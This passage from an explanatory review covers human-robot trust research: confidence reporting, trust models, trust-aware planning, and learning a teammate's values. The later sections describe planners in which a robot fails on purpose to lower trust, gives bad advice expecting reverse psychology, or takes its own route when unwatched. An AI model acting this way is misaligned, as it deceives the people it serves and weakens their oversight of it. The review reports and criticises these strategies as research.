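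A higher threshold made the robot reassess itself more often, which made its reports more accurate but took more computing time. Checking for surprise took about 0.003 seconds, and a full reassessment took 46 seconds on average. The robot was reporting whether it could reach its goal within 60 seconds of driving, a limit that excluded the time it spent on assessments. A soldier with a few seconds to decide would need a much faster simulator, or at least an immediate warning that the old report no longer applies.

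*Dynamic Competency Self-Assessment for Autonomous Agents* (2023) reports that an earlier version of the method performed significantly better than baseline methods on a delivery task. Neither paper reports a controlled study of whether updated reports help people make better decisions. The 2024 paper includes only a small demonstration with a human supervisor.

### Confidence or sensor readings

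Other experiments compared confidence with the evidence behind it. Wang, Pynadath and Hill (2015), in *Building Trust in a Human-Robot Team with Automatically Generated Explanations*, had people search a simulated town with a scouting robot. In each of three missions, the robot checked eight buildings for danger and recommended whether its teammate should wear protective gear. Putting on the gear took time, but a teammate who entered a dangerous building without it died, and the team had to start again.

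The robot used a partially observable Markov decision process to track the probability that each building was safe. It combined readings from a sensor for chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, a camera that could detect gunmen, and a microphone. It used sentence templates to turn parts of this calculation into explanations. Some participants had a robot that was always right, and others had one with a faulty camera that sometimes missed gunmen.

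In this pilot study, 121 people received either a recommendation alone or one with sensor readings and the expected consequences of not wearing the gear. Explanations raised people's ratings of how well they understood the robot from 5.2 to 5.8 out of 7, but did not significantly affect trust in the robot's ability or mission success. Wearing the gear every time was safe but slow, and Wang and colleagues suggest that people might have realised the camera was unreliable without knowing what to do about it.

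In a 2016 follow-up, Wang, Pynadath and Hill, in *Trust Calibration within a Human-Robot Team*, compared bare recommendations with two kinds of explanation. One gave the robot's confidence, for example 78%. The other listed what its sensors had detected, including what the microphone had picked up. With 140 participants in the analysis, the results for the faulty robot were:

| | Recommendation only | With sensor readings | With confidence |
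|---|---|---|---|
| Trust in its ability (1 to 7) | 4.31 | 6.07 | 6.15 |
| Felt understanding (1 to 7) | 3.66 | 5.71 | 5.51 |
| Recommendations followed | 74.2% | 81.5% | 84.6% |
| Correct decisions | 71.9% | 87.0% | 91.9% |
| Missions completed | 52.2% | 93.7% | 97.1% |

Both kinds of explanation significantly improved every measure in the table except how often people followed the robot. The two kinds didn't differ significantly from each other. With the robot that was always right, explanations didn't significantly change any of these measures.

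People were much better at telling the faulty robot's good advice from its bad advice when it stated its confidence. The total number of recommendations they followed doesn't show this. The robot was wrong about one time in six. If that held in every group, the averages imply that people given only a recommendation followed about 78% of its correct advice and 57% of its wrong advice, while people also given confidence statements followed about 96% of the correct advice and only 28% of the wrong advice.

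They could do this because the robot was usually less confident when it was wrong. Suppose the robot initially gives a building equal odds of being safe or dangerous. Its camera detects no gunmen, which it rates as nine times as likely in a safe building. But its microphone picks up hostile talk, which it rates as four times as likely in a dangerous one. The odds of safety are then 9 to 4, so the robot recommends going in without gear, but with only 69% confidence. If the microphone had picked up a friendly conversation instead, the odds would have been 36 to 1 and the confidence 97%. A participant who ignored every recommendation below 75% would catch the error without knowing anything about the camera.

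This may also explain why the pilot study found less. The example explanation in the 2015 paper mentions the chemical sensor and the camera but not the microphone. If the other explanations were similar, people often lacked the one reading that would have exposed the camera's mistake.

Participants trusted the faulty robot with confidence statements almost as much as the perfect robot (6.15 against 6.18). They probably didn't overtrust it, because they used it well, and Wang and colleagues suggest that they trusted it more because the explanations made it more useful. Wang and colleagues are more concerned that participants felt they understood the robot. A confidence of 69% doesn't show that the camera is broken, so someone who relied on it could choose the right gear but wouldn't know which part to repair.

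The experiments on levels of transparency also suggest that reporting uncertainty helps mainly when people have a decision to make. It helped Stowers and colleagues' participants, who had to accept or reject a planner's suggestions, but not the people who only monitored the robotic mule. RoboLeader's users also had a choice to make, but had to work out themselves how much to discount an hour-old fog report, whereas a robot that reports 69% has already done that calculation.

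### When the robot is confidently wrong

The robot calculates its confidence from the same model it uses to choose its actions, so if the model is wrong, the confidence is probably wrong too. If the street robot simulated its scan of the bag 10,000 times with the 80% chance of success it had assumed, it would get about 8,000 successes, give or take 40, even if the true chance was 50%. Running more simulations would make the estimate more precise but wouldn't correct it. The optimizer's curse would also tend to make the robot overconfident about the option it picked.

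The scouting robot's confidence was useful because its other sensors still worked. If the microphone had also failed and picked up only friendly talk, the robot would have reported 97% confidence that a building full of gunmen was safe. A better model of its camera would have helped. If the model had included the camera's failure to see anything in half of the buildings with gunmen, and in 90% of the safe ones, a clear image would have been only 1.8 times as likely in a safe building as in a dangerous one. Combined with hostile talk, that image would have given a 31% chance that the building was safe, and the robot would have recommended the gear. But a robot with this model would already be making better decisions, and warnings are most needed for robots without one.

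Israelsen and colleagues compare this problem to the Dunning-Kruger effect, the tendency of people with little skill to overestimate their ability. They argue that separating the five questions gives some protection. Confidence in the outcome means little if the plan is poor, and confidence in either means little if the model doesn't match reality. A robot that reports very good confidence in the outcome but low confidence in its model at least warns the soldier not to rely on it. They admit the protection is limited, because the robot still gets most of the data for these checks from its own version of the task.

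Checking for surprises brings in evidence from outside the model, but only about the quantities the robot monitors. Conlon and colleagues' robot compared its position with its predictions, so it would have noticed sand under its wheels but not mud on its camera. The robot also can't work out from a surprise alone what to change. If it can't identify the rough ground that slowed it down, its new simulations will leave that ground out, and it may be overconfident again.

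The most direct check is to compare the robot's past confidence with what happened. Researchers often use the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the predicted probability of success and the result, counted as 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. Lower scores are better. Suppose three robots each do ten scans, and each succeeds five times:

| Confidence reported | Brier score |
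|---|---|
| 90% before every scan | 0.41 |
| 50% before every scan | 0.25 |
| 90% before the successes, 10% before the failures | 0.01 |

All three robots scan equally well. The robot that always reports 50% is right about its average ability, but only the last robot can help the soldier decide which scans to believe. A low score on past scans doesn't guarantee good reports in new conditions, because a robot tested on clear days may be badly overconfident in its first dust storm.

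The soldier can sometimes catch an overconfident report if she also sees what it depends on. If robot B reports 97% and she has noticed mud on its camera, she needs to know how much that figure depends on the camera. Wang and colleagues tested confidence and sensor readings separately, so their study doesn't show whether people given both would question a high figure or accept it. Conlon and colleagues' participants followed even random labels, which suggests that many people would accept it.

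A correct confidence figure can still mislead the soldier if it refers to the wrong goal. When the robot reports very good confidence in earning an acceptable reward, that confidence depends on its own reward weights, which may give speed more importance than she does. In their 2024 study, Conlon and colleagues avoided part of this problem by having the robot report its confidence in reaching the goal within 60 seconds. The soldier could ask for the same kind of report about the chance of missing a bomb.

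## How outcomes change trust and how robots plan around it

People see a robot's report before it acts and the results afterwards. The results affect how much people trust the robot's next piece of advice. A robot that can predict how trust will change can allow for this when it chooses what to do.

Bhat, Lyons and colleagues (2024), in *Value Alignment and Trust in Human-Robot Interaction*, study this with a search task. A person searches a series of sites, some of which contain threats. At each site, a robot advises her whether to use a second, armoured robot, which keeps her from being hurt but takes time to deploy. She can accept or ignore the advice.

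She wants to stay unhurt and to finish quickly, so her reward at each site is a weighted sum of two losses:

reward = −(health weight × health loss) − (time weight × time loss)

The health loss is 10 if she meets a threat without the armoured robot, and the time loss is 10 if she uses the armoured robot. Each is 0 otherwise. The weights on health and time add up to 1. If her health weight is 0.8, using the armoured robot always loses her 0.2 × 10 = 2 points. Going without it loses her 8 points if there is a threat and nothing if there isn't. The advising robot has its own pair of weights, which might differ from hers, but trust can go wrong even when they match.

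### Trust as a tally of successes and failures

Bhat and colleagues describe the person's trust with a Beta distribution, a standard way to represent an uncertain quantity between 0 and 1. Its two parameters are α, a tally of good experiences with the robot, and β, a tally of bad ones. The mean trust is α / (α + β), so parameters of 6 and 4 give a mean trust of 0.60.

After each site, one of the tallies goes up. If a success is worth 1, it raises α to 7 and trust to 7 / 11, or 0.64. If a failure is worth 2, it raises β to 6 and lowers trust to 6 / 12, or 0.50. People differ in how much weight they give a success or a failure, so the robot estimates these weights for each person from the trust she reports.

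The model reproduces three properties of trust that *Reverse Psychology in Trust-Aware Human-Robot Interaction* (Guo, Shi and Yang, 2021) takes from earlier research. Current trust depends on trust a moment earlier. Failures change trust more than successes do. Trust also stabilizes with experience, because each new outcome is a smaller share of the total. Someone with parameters of 60 and 40 starts at the same 0.60, but a failure lowers her trust only to 0.59.

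The model also needs a rule for what counts as a success. Bhat and colleagues count the advice as a success if, by the person's own weights, it did at least as well as the opposite choice would have done at that site. She can usually tell, because she learns whether there was a threat.

Trust then affects whether she accepts the next piece of advice:

chance of accepting = trust + (1 − trust) × chance of making the same choice anyway

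The last term depends on the expected rewards of the two actions, again by her own weights:

chance of making the same choice anyway = e^(κ × A) / (e^(κ × A) + e^(κ × B))

A is the expected reward of the advised action, and B is the expected reward of the alternative. κ sets how reliably she picks the action with the higher expected reward. When κ is 0, she is equally likely to pick either one. Bhat and colleagues' simulated people had a κ of 1.

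Suppose the chance of a threat is 30% and the robot advises armour. The expected reward is −2 with armour and 0.3 × −8 = −2.4 without it. She would choose armour on her own about 60% of the time. With trust at 0.60, the chance that she accepts the advice is 0.60 + 0.40 × 0.60, or 84%. With no trust, it would still be 60%, because that is how often she would choose armour anyway.

### Why good advice can lower trust

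When the chance of a threat is 30%, wearing armour is the better choice, because she loses 2 points instead of an average of 2.4. But 70% of the time there is no threat and she would have lost nothing without armour, so the advice counts as a failure.

Suppose she searches ten sites, three of which contain threats, and starts with parameters of 6 and 4. The table compares a robot that advises armour every time with one that never does:

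| | Always advises armour | Never advises armour |
|---|---|---|
| Points lost if she follows the advice | 20 | 24 |
| Sites where the advice looks right | 3 | 7 |
| Her mean trust at the end | 0.33 | 0.57 |

She ends up trusting the robot with the better advice much less. Under the acceptance rule, the drop in trust from 0.60 to 0.33 lowers the chance that she follows its next recommendation from 84% to 73%, although nothing is wrong with the robot.

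This happens over a wider range of threat probabilities when she is more cautious. If both losses are 10, armour is the better choice whenever the chance of a threat is above (1 − w) / w, where w is her health weight. That threshold is 25% for a weight of 0.8 and 11% for a weight of 0.9. Advice to use armour looks wrong more often than right when the chance is below 50%. So for a person with a weight of 0.9, sound advice tends to look bad when the chance is between 11% and 50%.

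Bhat and colleagues found this effect in a simulation where the human and the robot were both extremely cautious. Trust was generally very low even though their weights agreed. The robot seems overcautious, Bhat and colleagues explain, because it maximises the expected reward while the human judges it by the observed reward. The robot's scan of an empty site usually indicated a threat level of around 10%. With a health weight of 0.95, armour is worth using when the threat level is above about 5%, so the robot would recommend it at most empty sites and lose trust each time.

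The simulated person loses trust here because of the rule that defines success. A real person might judge the advice differently. Someone who buys travel insurance doesn't usually decide it was a mistake when she gets home safely, and a soldier might see armour the same way. The robot could help by telling her in advance that she will probably not need the armour. But in Kox and colleagues' experiment, explanations didn't reduce the effect of a failure, so telling her the odds may not be enough.

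### Easy jobs first

If low trust makes people reject good advice or stop a capable robot, the robot may do better by earning some trust first. In *Trust-Aware Decision Making for Human-Robot Collaboration*, Chen, Nikolaidis and colleagues (2018) built a robot arm that plans this way while clearing a table with a person. In an earlier trial, inexperienced participants had stopped the arm from moving a wine glass because they feared it would drop the glass, although it was fully capable of the task.

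The table holds three sealed water bottles, a can of fish and a wine glass. Each time the robot reaches for an object, the person can let it continue or pick up the object herself. The team scores points as follows:

| | Bottle | Can | Glass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot succeeds | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Robot fails | 0 | −4 | −9 |
| Person steps in | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A person who thinks the robot has a 60% chance of succeeding with the glass expects 0.6 × 3 − 0.4 × 9 = −1.8 points from letting it try. In Chen and colleagues' model of human choices, she would let it try about 14% of the time. If she thought its chance was 90%, she would expect +1.8 points and let it try about 86% of the time. She loses no points if the robot fails with a bottle, so she is likely to let it try even if she hardly trusts it.

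Chen and colleagues used ratings from 222 people online to learn how trust changes. The participants watched videos of the robot and rated their trust in it after each object. Trust rose after successes and fell after failures, and it fell most when it had been high. When people stepped in, trust stayed about the same or dropped slightly, since they never saw whether the robot would have succeeded. A model in which people's choices depended on trust fitted the data only a little better than one that ignored trust, and it had more parameters.

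They then put the trust model into a partially observable Markov decision process, with seven levels of trust as the hidden part of the state. The robot updates its estimate of the person's trust from what happens, and looks for the order of objects that earns the team the most points over the whole task. The resulting plan, called the trust-POMDP, starts with the bottles and leaves the glass until last. A robot that ignores changes in trust starts with the glass, the most valuable object.

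In an online test with 201 people, teams with the trust-POMDP robot scored significantly more points. People on these teams stepped in 54% less often for the can and 31% less often for the glass. In a test with the real robot and 20 people, nobody in the trust-POMDP group stepped in for the can, and the group stepped in 71% less often for the glass. The robot always succeeded in these tests, so every intervention lost the team points.

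People's average trust over the task didn't differ significantly between the two robots. Chen and colleagues suggest that an early success raises trust more than a later one, so the robot that began with the glass gained a lot of trust from the people who let it continue. The trust-POMDP robot seems to have benefited from having people's trust when it reached for the glass. The tests don't show that it needed to estimate trust, though, because a robot with a fixed rule to leave fragile objects until last might have done just as well.

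### Failing on purpose

Chen and colleagues also calculated what the robot should do if it had a 90% chance of dropping the glass. Letting it try would be worth 0.1 × 3 − 0.9 × 9 = −7.8 points on average, so the team would do better if the person stepped in. When the robot could only try its best, it planned to start with the glass, while the person's trust was still low and she was more likely to step in.

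They then allowed the robot to fail on purpose and reduced the reward for each bottle to 0.3. The new plan started with the can, to find out how much the person trusted the robot. If she let it continue, the robot deliberately failed with the bottles so that she would trust it less and step in for the glass. If she took the can herself, the robot did not fail on purpose.

With the smaller reward, failing with all three bottles gives up 0.9 points, which is worthwhile if it makes her about 12 percentage points more likely to rescue the glass. At the original reward of 1 point per bottle, failing would have to make her about 38 percentage points more likely to do so.

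In 10,000 simulated runs, this plan scored an average of −1.36, compared with −1.65 for a plan that tried to maximise trust. The gain is modest, and Chen and colleagues did not test deliberate failures on people. They explain that their robot arm can't speak. A robot that could warn the person that it would probably drop the glass would get the same benefit without failing at anything, and she would keep an accurate view of how well it handles bottles. Deliberate failure corrects her trust in the robot for one job but distorts it for another. The model can't represent this problem because it uses a single number for trust in the whole robot.

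### Expected plans and better plans

A supervisor who isn't working alongside the robot has to decide whether to watch it. In *Trust-Aware Planning*, Zahedi and Sreedharan (2021) consider a robot that knows a better plan than the one its supervisor expects, for instance because her map is out of date. She stops the robot if she sees it do something that looks wrong. The robot can follow the worse plan she expects, explain its own plan to her, or follow its own plan without explaining it and risk being stopped if she is watching.

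The model has four levels of trust, and the more a person trusts the robot, the less often she watches it. Her trust rises by a level when the robot follows the expected plan. It also rises when the robot reaches the goal unwatched, by any route. It falls if she catches the robot doing something she considers wrong.

In a demonstration with a simulated Mars rover, the chance of being watched was 100%, 74%, 49% and 24% at the four levels, from lowest to highest trust. Suppose the expected plan has a cost of 30, the robot's own plan has a cost of 10, and being stopped partway has a cost of 60. At the highest level of trust, the average cost of the robot's own plan is 0.76 × 10 + 0.24 × 60 = 22, which is below 30. One level down, it is 0.51 × 10 + 0.49 × 60 = 34.5, which is above 30. The policy calculated for the rover likewise followed the expected plan at every level except the highest. Starting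 from the lowest level, its expected total cost was 179, compared with 416 if the rover always did what the supervisor expected.

Zahedi and Sreedharan also ran an experiment with 79 students, who supervised a simulated robot for ten rounds. In each round, they could watch the robot or label images for extra points, and they lost points if the robot failed. One group's robot followed the plan people expected at the two lower levels of trust and its own plan at the two higher levels. In the last round, this group's average trust was 0.74 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.55 for a robot that chose between the plans at random and 0.39 for one that always followed its own plan. Trust grew fastest when the robot always did what people expected, but this was less efficient.

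It is unclear how much planning around trust reduced cost. The reported average cost is 156 for the robot that planned around trust and 3,170 for the one that always followed the expected plan. But the standard deviation reported for the second figure, 4,045, is much too large to be consistent with the test result beside it. The analysis also left out everyone who had watched the robot in three rounds or fewer, and some of them may have trusted it most.

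The comparison did not include a robot that explained itself, although explanations are part of Zahedi and Sreedharan's model. Participants' map differed from the robot's, so a short message about a blocked corridor might have let the robot take the more efficient route while they watched.

### Adjusting what people see

A robot can also respond to people's trust by changing how much information it shows. *Human Trust-based Feedback Control* (Akash, McMahon and colleagues, 2020) tested this with a similar search task. Participants searched buildings that had an even chance of containing gunmen, and chose between light and heavy armour. Light armour took 3 seconds and heavy armour 7, but meeting gunmen in light armour added a 20-second penalty. A robot that was right 70% of the time recommended which armour to wear.

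The simplest display showed only the robot's finding and recommendation. A medium display added a bar showing the level of danger, and the fullest also added seven thermal images of the building's interior. Akash and colleagues used data from 196 people online to model how each display changes a person's trust and workload. They inferred trust from whether people agreed with the robot, and workload from how long they took to answer.

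The most detailed display was usually the most likely to turn high trust into low trust. This loss of trust was often a good thing. When the robot recommends light armour, there is still a 30% chance of gunmen, so following the advice takes an average of 0.7 × 3 + 0.3 × 23 = 9 seconds, while wearing heavy armour always takes 7. A person who sees only the recommendation should ignore it and wear heavy armour every time, but participants didn't know how often the robot was wrong. The thermal images gave them a chance to spot which recommendations to reject.

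The images also took effort to study, and were more likely than any other display to keep a busy person's workload high. Akash and colleagues conclude that more transparency isn't always better. They designed controllers that estimate the person's trust and workload and then choose a display, with rewards for correct and quick decisions. They compared three controllers with a system that didn't adapt, in tests with people, and report that adapting the display can improve the team's performance.

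Trust, as their model defines it, is very close to reliance. A person in the high-trust state agrees with the robot about 98% of the time, and a person in the low-trust state disagrees more than 99% of the time. If the soldier sees a warm figure in a thermal image and chooses heavy armour against the robot's advice, the controller treats this as evidence of low trust. But she may still trust the robot in general and have noticed one mistake. The estimate could still help the controller choose a display, but it is a weaker measure of her attitude than the word "trust" implies.

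### When bad advice pays

All these robots depend on a model of how people behave when trust is low. Guo and colleagues compared two such models in simulations of a 15-site search, where a robot advises a person whether to wear protective gear. In the "disuse" model, a person who doesn't trust the robot decides for herself, while in the "reverse psychology" model she does the opposite of what it advises.

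If the robot assumes reverse psychology, meaning that its teammate does the opposite of what it advises when she doesn't trust it, it can do better by giving bad advice. Suppose her trust is one third and the robot is sure there is a threat. By Guo and colleagues' figures, the loss from meeting the threat is 61 points with gear and 110 without. If the robot honestly advises gear, she wears it a third of the time, and the average loss is 94. If it advises against gear, she wears it two thirds of the time, and the average loss is 77.

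The bad advice also makes the next lie more effective. When she finds a threat after the robot told her not to bother with gear, she trusts it less and is even more likely to do the opposite of what it recommends next time. Guo and colleagues found that when trust starts low, the robot tries to lower it further.

To address this, they gave the robot a bonus for gaining trust, which was largest at the early sites. The table shows the average total reward over 10,000 simulated missions for a robot with accurate sensors and a person with low initial trust. Numbers closer to zero are better.

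| What the robot assumes | Person does the opposite | Person decides for herself |
|---|---|---|
| She will do the opposite | −768 | −809 |
| She will do the opposite, with a bonus for trust | −833 | −763 |
| She will decide for herself | −878 | −711 |

The manipulative robot gets the best result if people do the opposite of what it says, and the worst if they decide for themselves. Final trust in the robot was 0.22 in both cases. Guo and colleagues cite research on reverse psychology between people, but they tested their robot only on simulated people. A designer who isn't sure how people behave therefore has a practical reason to avoid this strategy, apart from any ethical one.

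When the robot assumed that a distrustful person would decide for herself, it didn't manipulate her. It treated its own readings as more accurate than her information, so it had nothing to gain from losing her trust. When Guo and colleagues had the robot treat her information as more accurate instead, low trust became more valuable than high trust.

### The objection that this is manipulation

A robot that plans around a person's trust treats that trust as something it can change to get a better result. Guo and colleagues warn that manipulation may help with the task in the short term but eventually lead people to stop using the robot. The robot may also have an incentive to weaken a safeguard. The soldier protects the team from the robot's mistakes by watching and overruling it, but Zahedi and Sreedharan's robot gains the most when she isn't watching.

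One reply is that a robot can influence trust without deceiving people. Chen and colleagues' robot earned trust by successfully moving bottles in front of people. Rezaei Khavas and colleagues describe the trust-POMDP as a way to raise trust when people rely on a robot too little and lower it when they rely on it too much, as calibration requires.

One test of a strategy is whether it would still work if the person knew about it. If the soldier knew that her robot did easy jobs first to show her what it could do, she would probably approve. If she knew that it gave her bad advice because it expected her to do the opposite, she would start following the advice, and the strategy would fail. Deliberate failure would also stop working, because she would no longer treat a dropped bottle as evidence. The result is less clear for Zahedi and Sreedharan's robot, which takes unexpected routes when unwatched.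 If she knew this, she might accept it because the routes were better, or she might watch the robot more.

But even genuine successes can mislead her, because a robot that can carry bottles may still drop a glass. Chen and colleagues' robot would avoid building trust in that case if its model correctly predicted that it was likely to drop the glass. If the model wrongly predicted that it could carry the glass safely, the robot would follow the same plan as a capable robot. It would build up her trust by carrying the bottles and then break the glass when she was least likely to step in.

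Zahedi and Sreedharan assume in their method that the robot's model of the task is correct, so complete trust does no harm. If the model might be wrong, they suggest adding a large penalty for failures that happen while nobody is watching. In the example with costs of 30, 10 and 60, suppose the robot's own plan had a 10% chance of failing unwatched, at a cost of 200. Its average cost at the highest level of trust would rise from 22 to about 36, and the robot would go back to the expected plan. The penalty only works if the robot can estimate reasonably well how likely it is to be wrong.

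The bonus for gaining trust is a weaker safeguard. It stopped Guo and colleagues' robot from seeking low trust in most situations, but the robot still gave manipulative advice at the last site, where future trust no longer mattered. The bonus also reduced the team's reward in some cases when trust started low.

A bonus for trust can encourage bad advice. In the armour task with a 30% chance of a threat, advising armour saves an average of 0.4 points if the person always follows the advice. But that advice looks right only 30% of the time, while advising against armour looks right 70% of the time. If the robot got a bonus of more than 1 point each time its advice looked right, it would score higher by advising against armour, gaining the person's trust while exposing them to more danger than they would accept by their own weights.

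### Enough trust for the job

*Steps Towards Satisficing Distributed Dynamic Team Trust* (Hunt, Baber and colleagues, 2023) proposes a different target for the robot, the minimum level of trust acceptable for the situation. "Satisficing" means settling for what is good enough. The required level can change during a mission, so trust that is enough for one task might be too little for the next.

In *Active Trust Management for Successful Human-Robot Teaming*, Webb and Hunt (2026) develop this into a plan for whole missions. The robot estimates people's trust from signs such as how often they override it and how close they stay to it. If trust is too low for the task, the robot can try to raise it, for example by explaining itself. If people trust it too much, it can warn them that a task may be beyond its abilities. It can also hand over more control, so that the task requires less trust.

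For example, a slow robot mapping an empty building might work alone if people trust it. An unreliable drone flying near civilians should give up some control. Webb and Hunt want teams to agree on such rules before a mission, including when the robot must tell people it is unsure. People could then predict some of the robot's responses to low trust and object to them in advance.

Their framework removes the motive to raise trust without limit, though they don't present it as an answer to the manipulation objection, and nobody appears to have tested it as a whole as of October 2026. In the armour task, a soldier whose trust had fallen to 0.33 could still make a good decision if the robot showed her the 30% chance of a threat and left the choice to her, so the robot wouldn't need to give her worse advice to win back her trust.

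Below the required level, though, the robot has the same motive as before, and someone has to decide where that level is. Webb and Hunt also suggest that a robot might rebuild trust by staying close to people and moving in step with them, which could work without giving people any evidence that the robot is reliable. A soldier might trust a robot because it walked beside her, even if its camera was still covered in mud. Handing her control avoids this problem because it isn't meant to change her attitude, but it only helps if she has the time and skill to take over.

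## Matching the robot's values to its teammate's

The soldier and her robot can disagree about what to do even when the robot's estimate of the threat is exactly right. Suppose both know there is a 50% chance of a threat at the next site. In the search task with equal losses, armour is worth using when the chance of a threat is above the time weight divided by the health weight. The soldier's health weight is 0.8, so her threshold is 0.2 / 0.8, or 25%. If the robot's health weight is 0.55, its threshold is 0.45 / 0.55, or about 82%, so at 50% only the soldier would choose armour.

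| | Expected loss with armour | Expected loss without armour | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| By the soldier's weights | 2 | 4 | Armour |
| By the robot's weights | 4.5 | 2.75 | No armour |

The robot will advise against armour, but the soldier should ignore that advice, given her own weights. Neither would use armour when the chance is below 25%, and both would when it is above 82%. Between those values they disagree, however good the robot's sensors are.

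*Owning Decisions*, an article on AI decision-support systems, distinguishes disagreements about facts from disagreements about how much those facts should count. It treats the second kind as especially pressing if we want a decision to be the person's own, because a system can get every fact right and still promote values its user doesn't hold.

### When different weights cost trust

Bhat and colleagues simulated the search task with many combinations of human and robot health weights. The simulated person's final trust in the robot formed four regions across these combinations. Trust generally rose when both were cautious or both were willing to take risks. It could fall very low when one was cautious and the other took risks. The fall was much larger when 70% of sites were likely to contain a threat than when 30% were.

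The robot's scans roughly explain these regions. They typically gave a threat level near 10% at an empty site and near 90% at a site with a threat. Armour is worth using at 90% for anyone with a health weight above about 0.53, but at 10% only for someone with a weight above about 0.91. Robots with weights of 0.6 and 0.85 would therefore give the same advice at most sites, and a person with either weight would be happy with both. A robot with a weight of 0.4 would advise against armour everywhere.

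Suppose this last robot advises the soldier. Its advice looks right to her at every empty site and wrong at every site with a threat. If a failure changes her trust twice as much as a success, her trust will eventually settle at about 0.7 / (0.7 + 0.6) = 0.54 when 30% of sites contain threats, and at about 0.3 / (0.3 + 1.4) = 0.18 when 70% do.

Bhat and colleagues conclude that matching values is necessary for trust only when the risk is high. But mismatched values can still do harm in a quiet town, because the robot would send the soldier unprotected into the few houses with gunmen. She would have had little warning, since its advice looked right at all the empty houses.

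They also compared simulations of a robot that learned and adopted the person's weights with one that kept a health weight of 0.5. For people with weights below 0.5, there was no clear difference because, with equal losses, these people never want armour and the fixed robot never recommends it. For people with higher weights, the fixed robot lost more trust as threats became more common, while the adaptive robot kept their trust. But copying the person's weights exactly wasn't always best, since trust also ended up low when both partners were extremely cautious. Bhat and colleagues suggest looking for a compromise between full alignment and none, though they didn't test one.

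### Learning her weights from a choice

To adopt the soldier's weights, the robot first has to learn them. It can do this through inverse reinforcement learning, which looks for the reward weights that would explain someone's behaviour, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning looks for the behaviour that earns the most of a given reward. In the Bayesian version, the robot starts with a prior, which assigns a probability to each weight the person might have, and updates these probabilities after each choice the person makes.

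If she rejects the robot's advice, the update is

new belief in w ∝ old belief in w × (1 − trust) × chance that someone with weight w would choose the opposite action

where ∝ means that the robot then rescales its beliefs so that they add up to 1. The last factor comes from the same rule as before, in which people usually but not always pick the action with the higher expected reward.

Suppose the robot assigns equal probability to the soldier's health weight being 0.8 or 0.55. The chance of a threat is 50% and her trust is 0.60. The robot advises against armour, but she uses the armour anyway.

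| Possible health weight | Belief before | Chance of choosing armour herself | Product | Belief after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.50 | 0.88 | 0.50 × 0.40 × 0.88 = 0.176 | 0.86 |
| 0.55 | 0.50 | 0.15 | 0.50 × 0.40 × 0.15 = 0.030 | 0.14 |

Bhat and colleagues' robot considers every weight from 0 to 1 instead of two, and its estimate is the average weighted by its beliefs. Here the average rises from about 0.68 to 0.76. A robot that adopted 0.76 as its own weight would recommend armour whenever the chance of a threat was above about 32%, so it would agree with her the next time the chance was 50%.

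Her trust made no difference to this result, because the factor of 0.40 applies to both rows. Trust does matter when she accepts the advice, since she might have done so only because she trusts the robot. If she had followed the advice and gone in without armour, the robot's belief in a weight of 0.8 would have fallen from 50% to 41%, or only to 48% with trust at 0.90. The robot therefore learns less from accepted advice when the person trusts it more, and it would take a long time to notice if she kept following advice that doesn't suit her.

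The update also assumes that the robot and the person agree about the facts. The soldier might have used armour because she saw a curtain move and thought the chance of a threat was 90%. At 90%, even a person with a weight of 0.55 would be slightly better off with armour. The robot would still use 50%, so it would wrongly take her choice as evidence that she cares more about her health than it had estimated.

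### Tests with people

Bhat and Shi (2023) tested this kind of learning in *Evaluating the Impact of Personalized Value Alignment in Human-Robot Interaction*, with 30 University of Michigan students in one experiment and 24 in another. Each student completed three simulated missions of 40 sites. Deploying the armoured robot took about 15 seconds, and meeting a threat without it reduced health by 5 points. Participants saw a drone's estimate of the threat before each choice and reported their trust on a slider after each site.

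Everyone worked with three advising robots, one per mission, in an order that varied between participants:

- The non-learner assumed that the participant had the same weights as its own, which were fixed.
- The non-adaptive learner estimated the participant's weights and used them to predict her trust and choices, but still gave the advice that was best by its own weights.
- The adaptive learner estimated the participant's weights and adopted them.

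In the first experiment, the robots started with an informed prior. Bhat and Shi had built it from the choices of earlier participants in the same task, who mostly cared more about health than time. In the second, the prior was uniform, so every health weight from 0 to 1 was equally likely at the start. The averages were:

| Prior | Robot | Trust (0 to 1) | Advice followed (of 40) | Intention to rely on it (1 to 7) | Team performance |
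|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Informed | Non-learner | 0.73 | 36.0 | 4.34 | 61.5 |
| Informed | Non-adaptive learner | 0.71 | 35.3 | 4.10 | 60.3 |
| Informed | Adaptive learner | 0.72 | 36.0 | 3.70 | 55.8 |
| Uniform | Non-learner | 0.42 | 28.2 | 2.16 | 45.9 |
| Uniform | Non-adaptive learner | 0.45 | 28.7 | 2.38 | 49.1 |
| Uniform | Adaptive learner | 0.65 | 35.6 | 3.58 | 51.6 |

With the informed prior, trust didn't differ significantly between the robots, and people intended to rely less on the adaptive learner than on the non-learner. With the uniform prior, people trusted the adaptive learner significantly more than either of the other robots, followed its advice more often and intended to rely on it more. They also reported a lower workload and less frustration.

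The non-adaptive learner did little better than the non-learner, although it estimated each person's weights throughout the mission. A robot doesn't seem to gain much trust by learning what a teammate wants if it goes on pursuing something else. Unlike the adaptive learner, it also has an incentive to get a person to do what scores best by its own weights, and it can predict when she will reject its advice.

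Team performance didn't differ significantly in either experiment. The performance score combined the health and time remaining, weighted by the preference each participant stated before the mission. Bhat and colleagues suggest that people saw enough information to make their own decisions, and made similar choices whichever robot advised them. If so, people agreed more with the adaptive learner because it more often recommended what they would have done anyway.

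That can still be useful, since participants found the work less tiring and frustrating. But they thought they were performing better with the adaptive learner, which the scores don't clearly support. Performance rose from 45.9 to 51.6, but there were only 24 participants and their scores varied widely, so the experiment could easily have failed to detect a real improvement of that size. A task in which people knew less than the robot would be a better test, because they would have more to gain from good advice.

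### How much the starting weights matter

In the first experiment, the informed prior probably gave all three robots weights close to what most participants wanted, so the adaptive learner had little to correct. The result suggests that adjusting to each person adds little when the robot's starting weights already suit the group, but it doesn't show that shared values are unimportant for trust.

The fixed weights in the second experiment were probably much worse. In *Effect of Adapting to Human Preferences on Trust in Human-Robot Teaming*, Bhat, Lyons and colleagues (2023) describe a smaller study with the same three robots. They also used the uniform prior to set the weights of the two robots that didn't adapt. The prior's average is 0.5, so these robots would have given health and time equal importance. If Bhat and Shi did the same in their second experiment, only the adaptive robot could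 correct poor initial weights.

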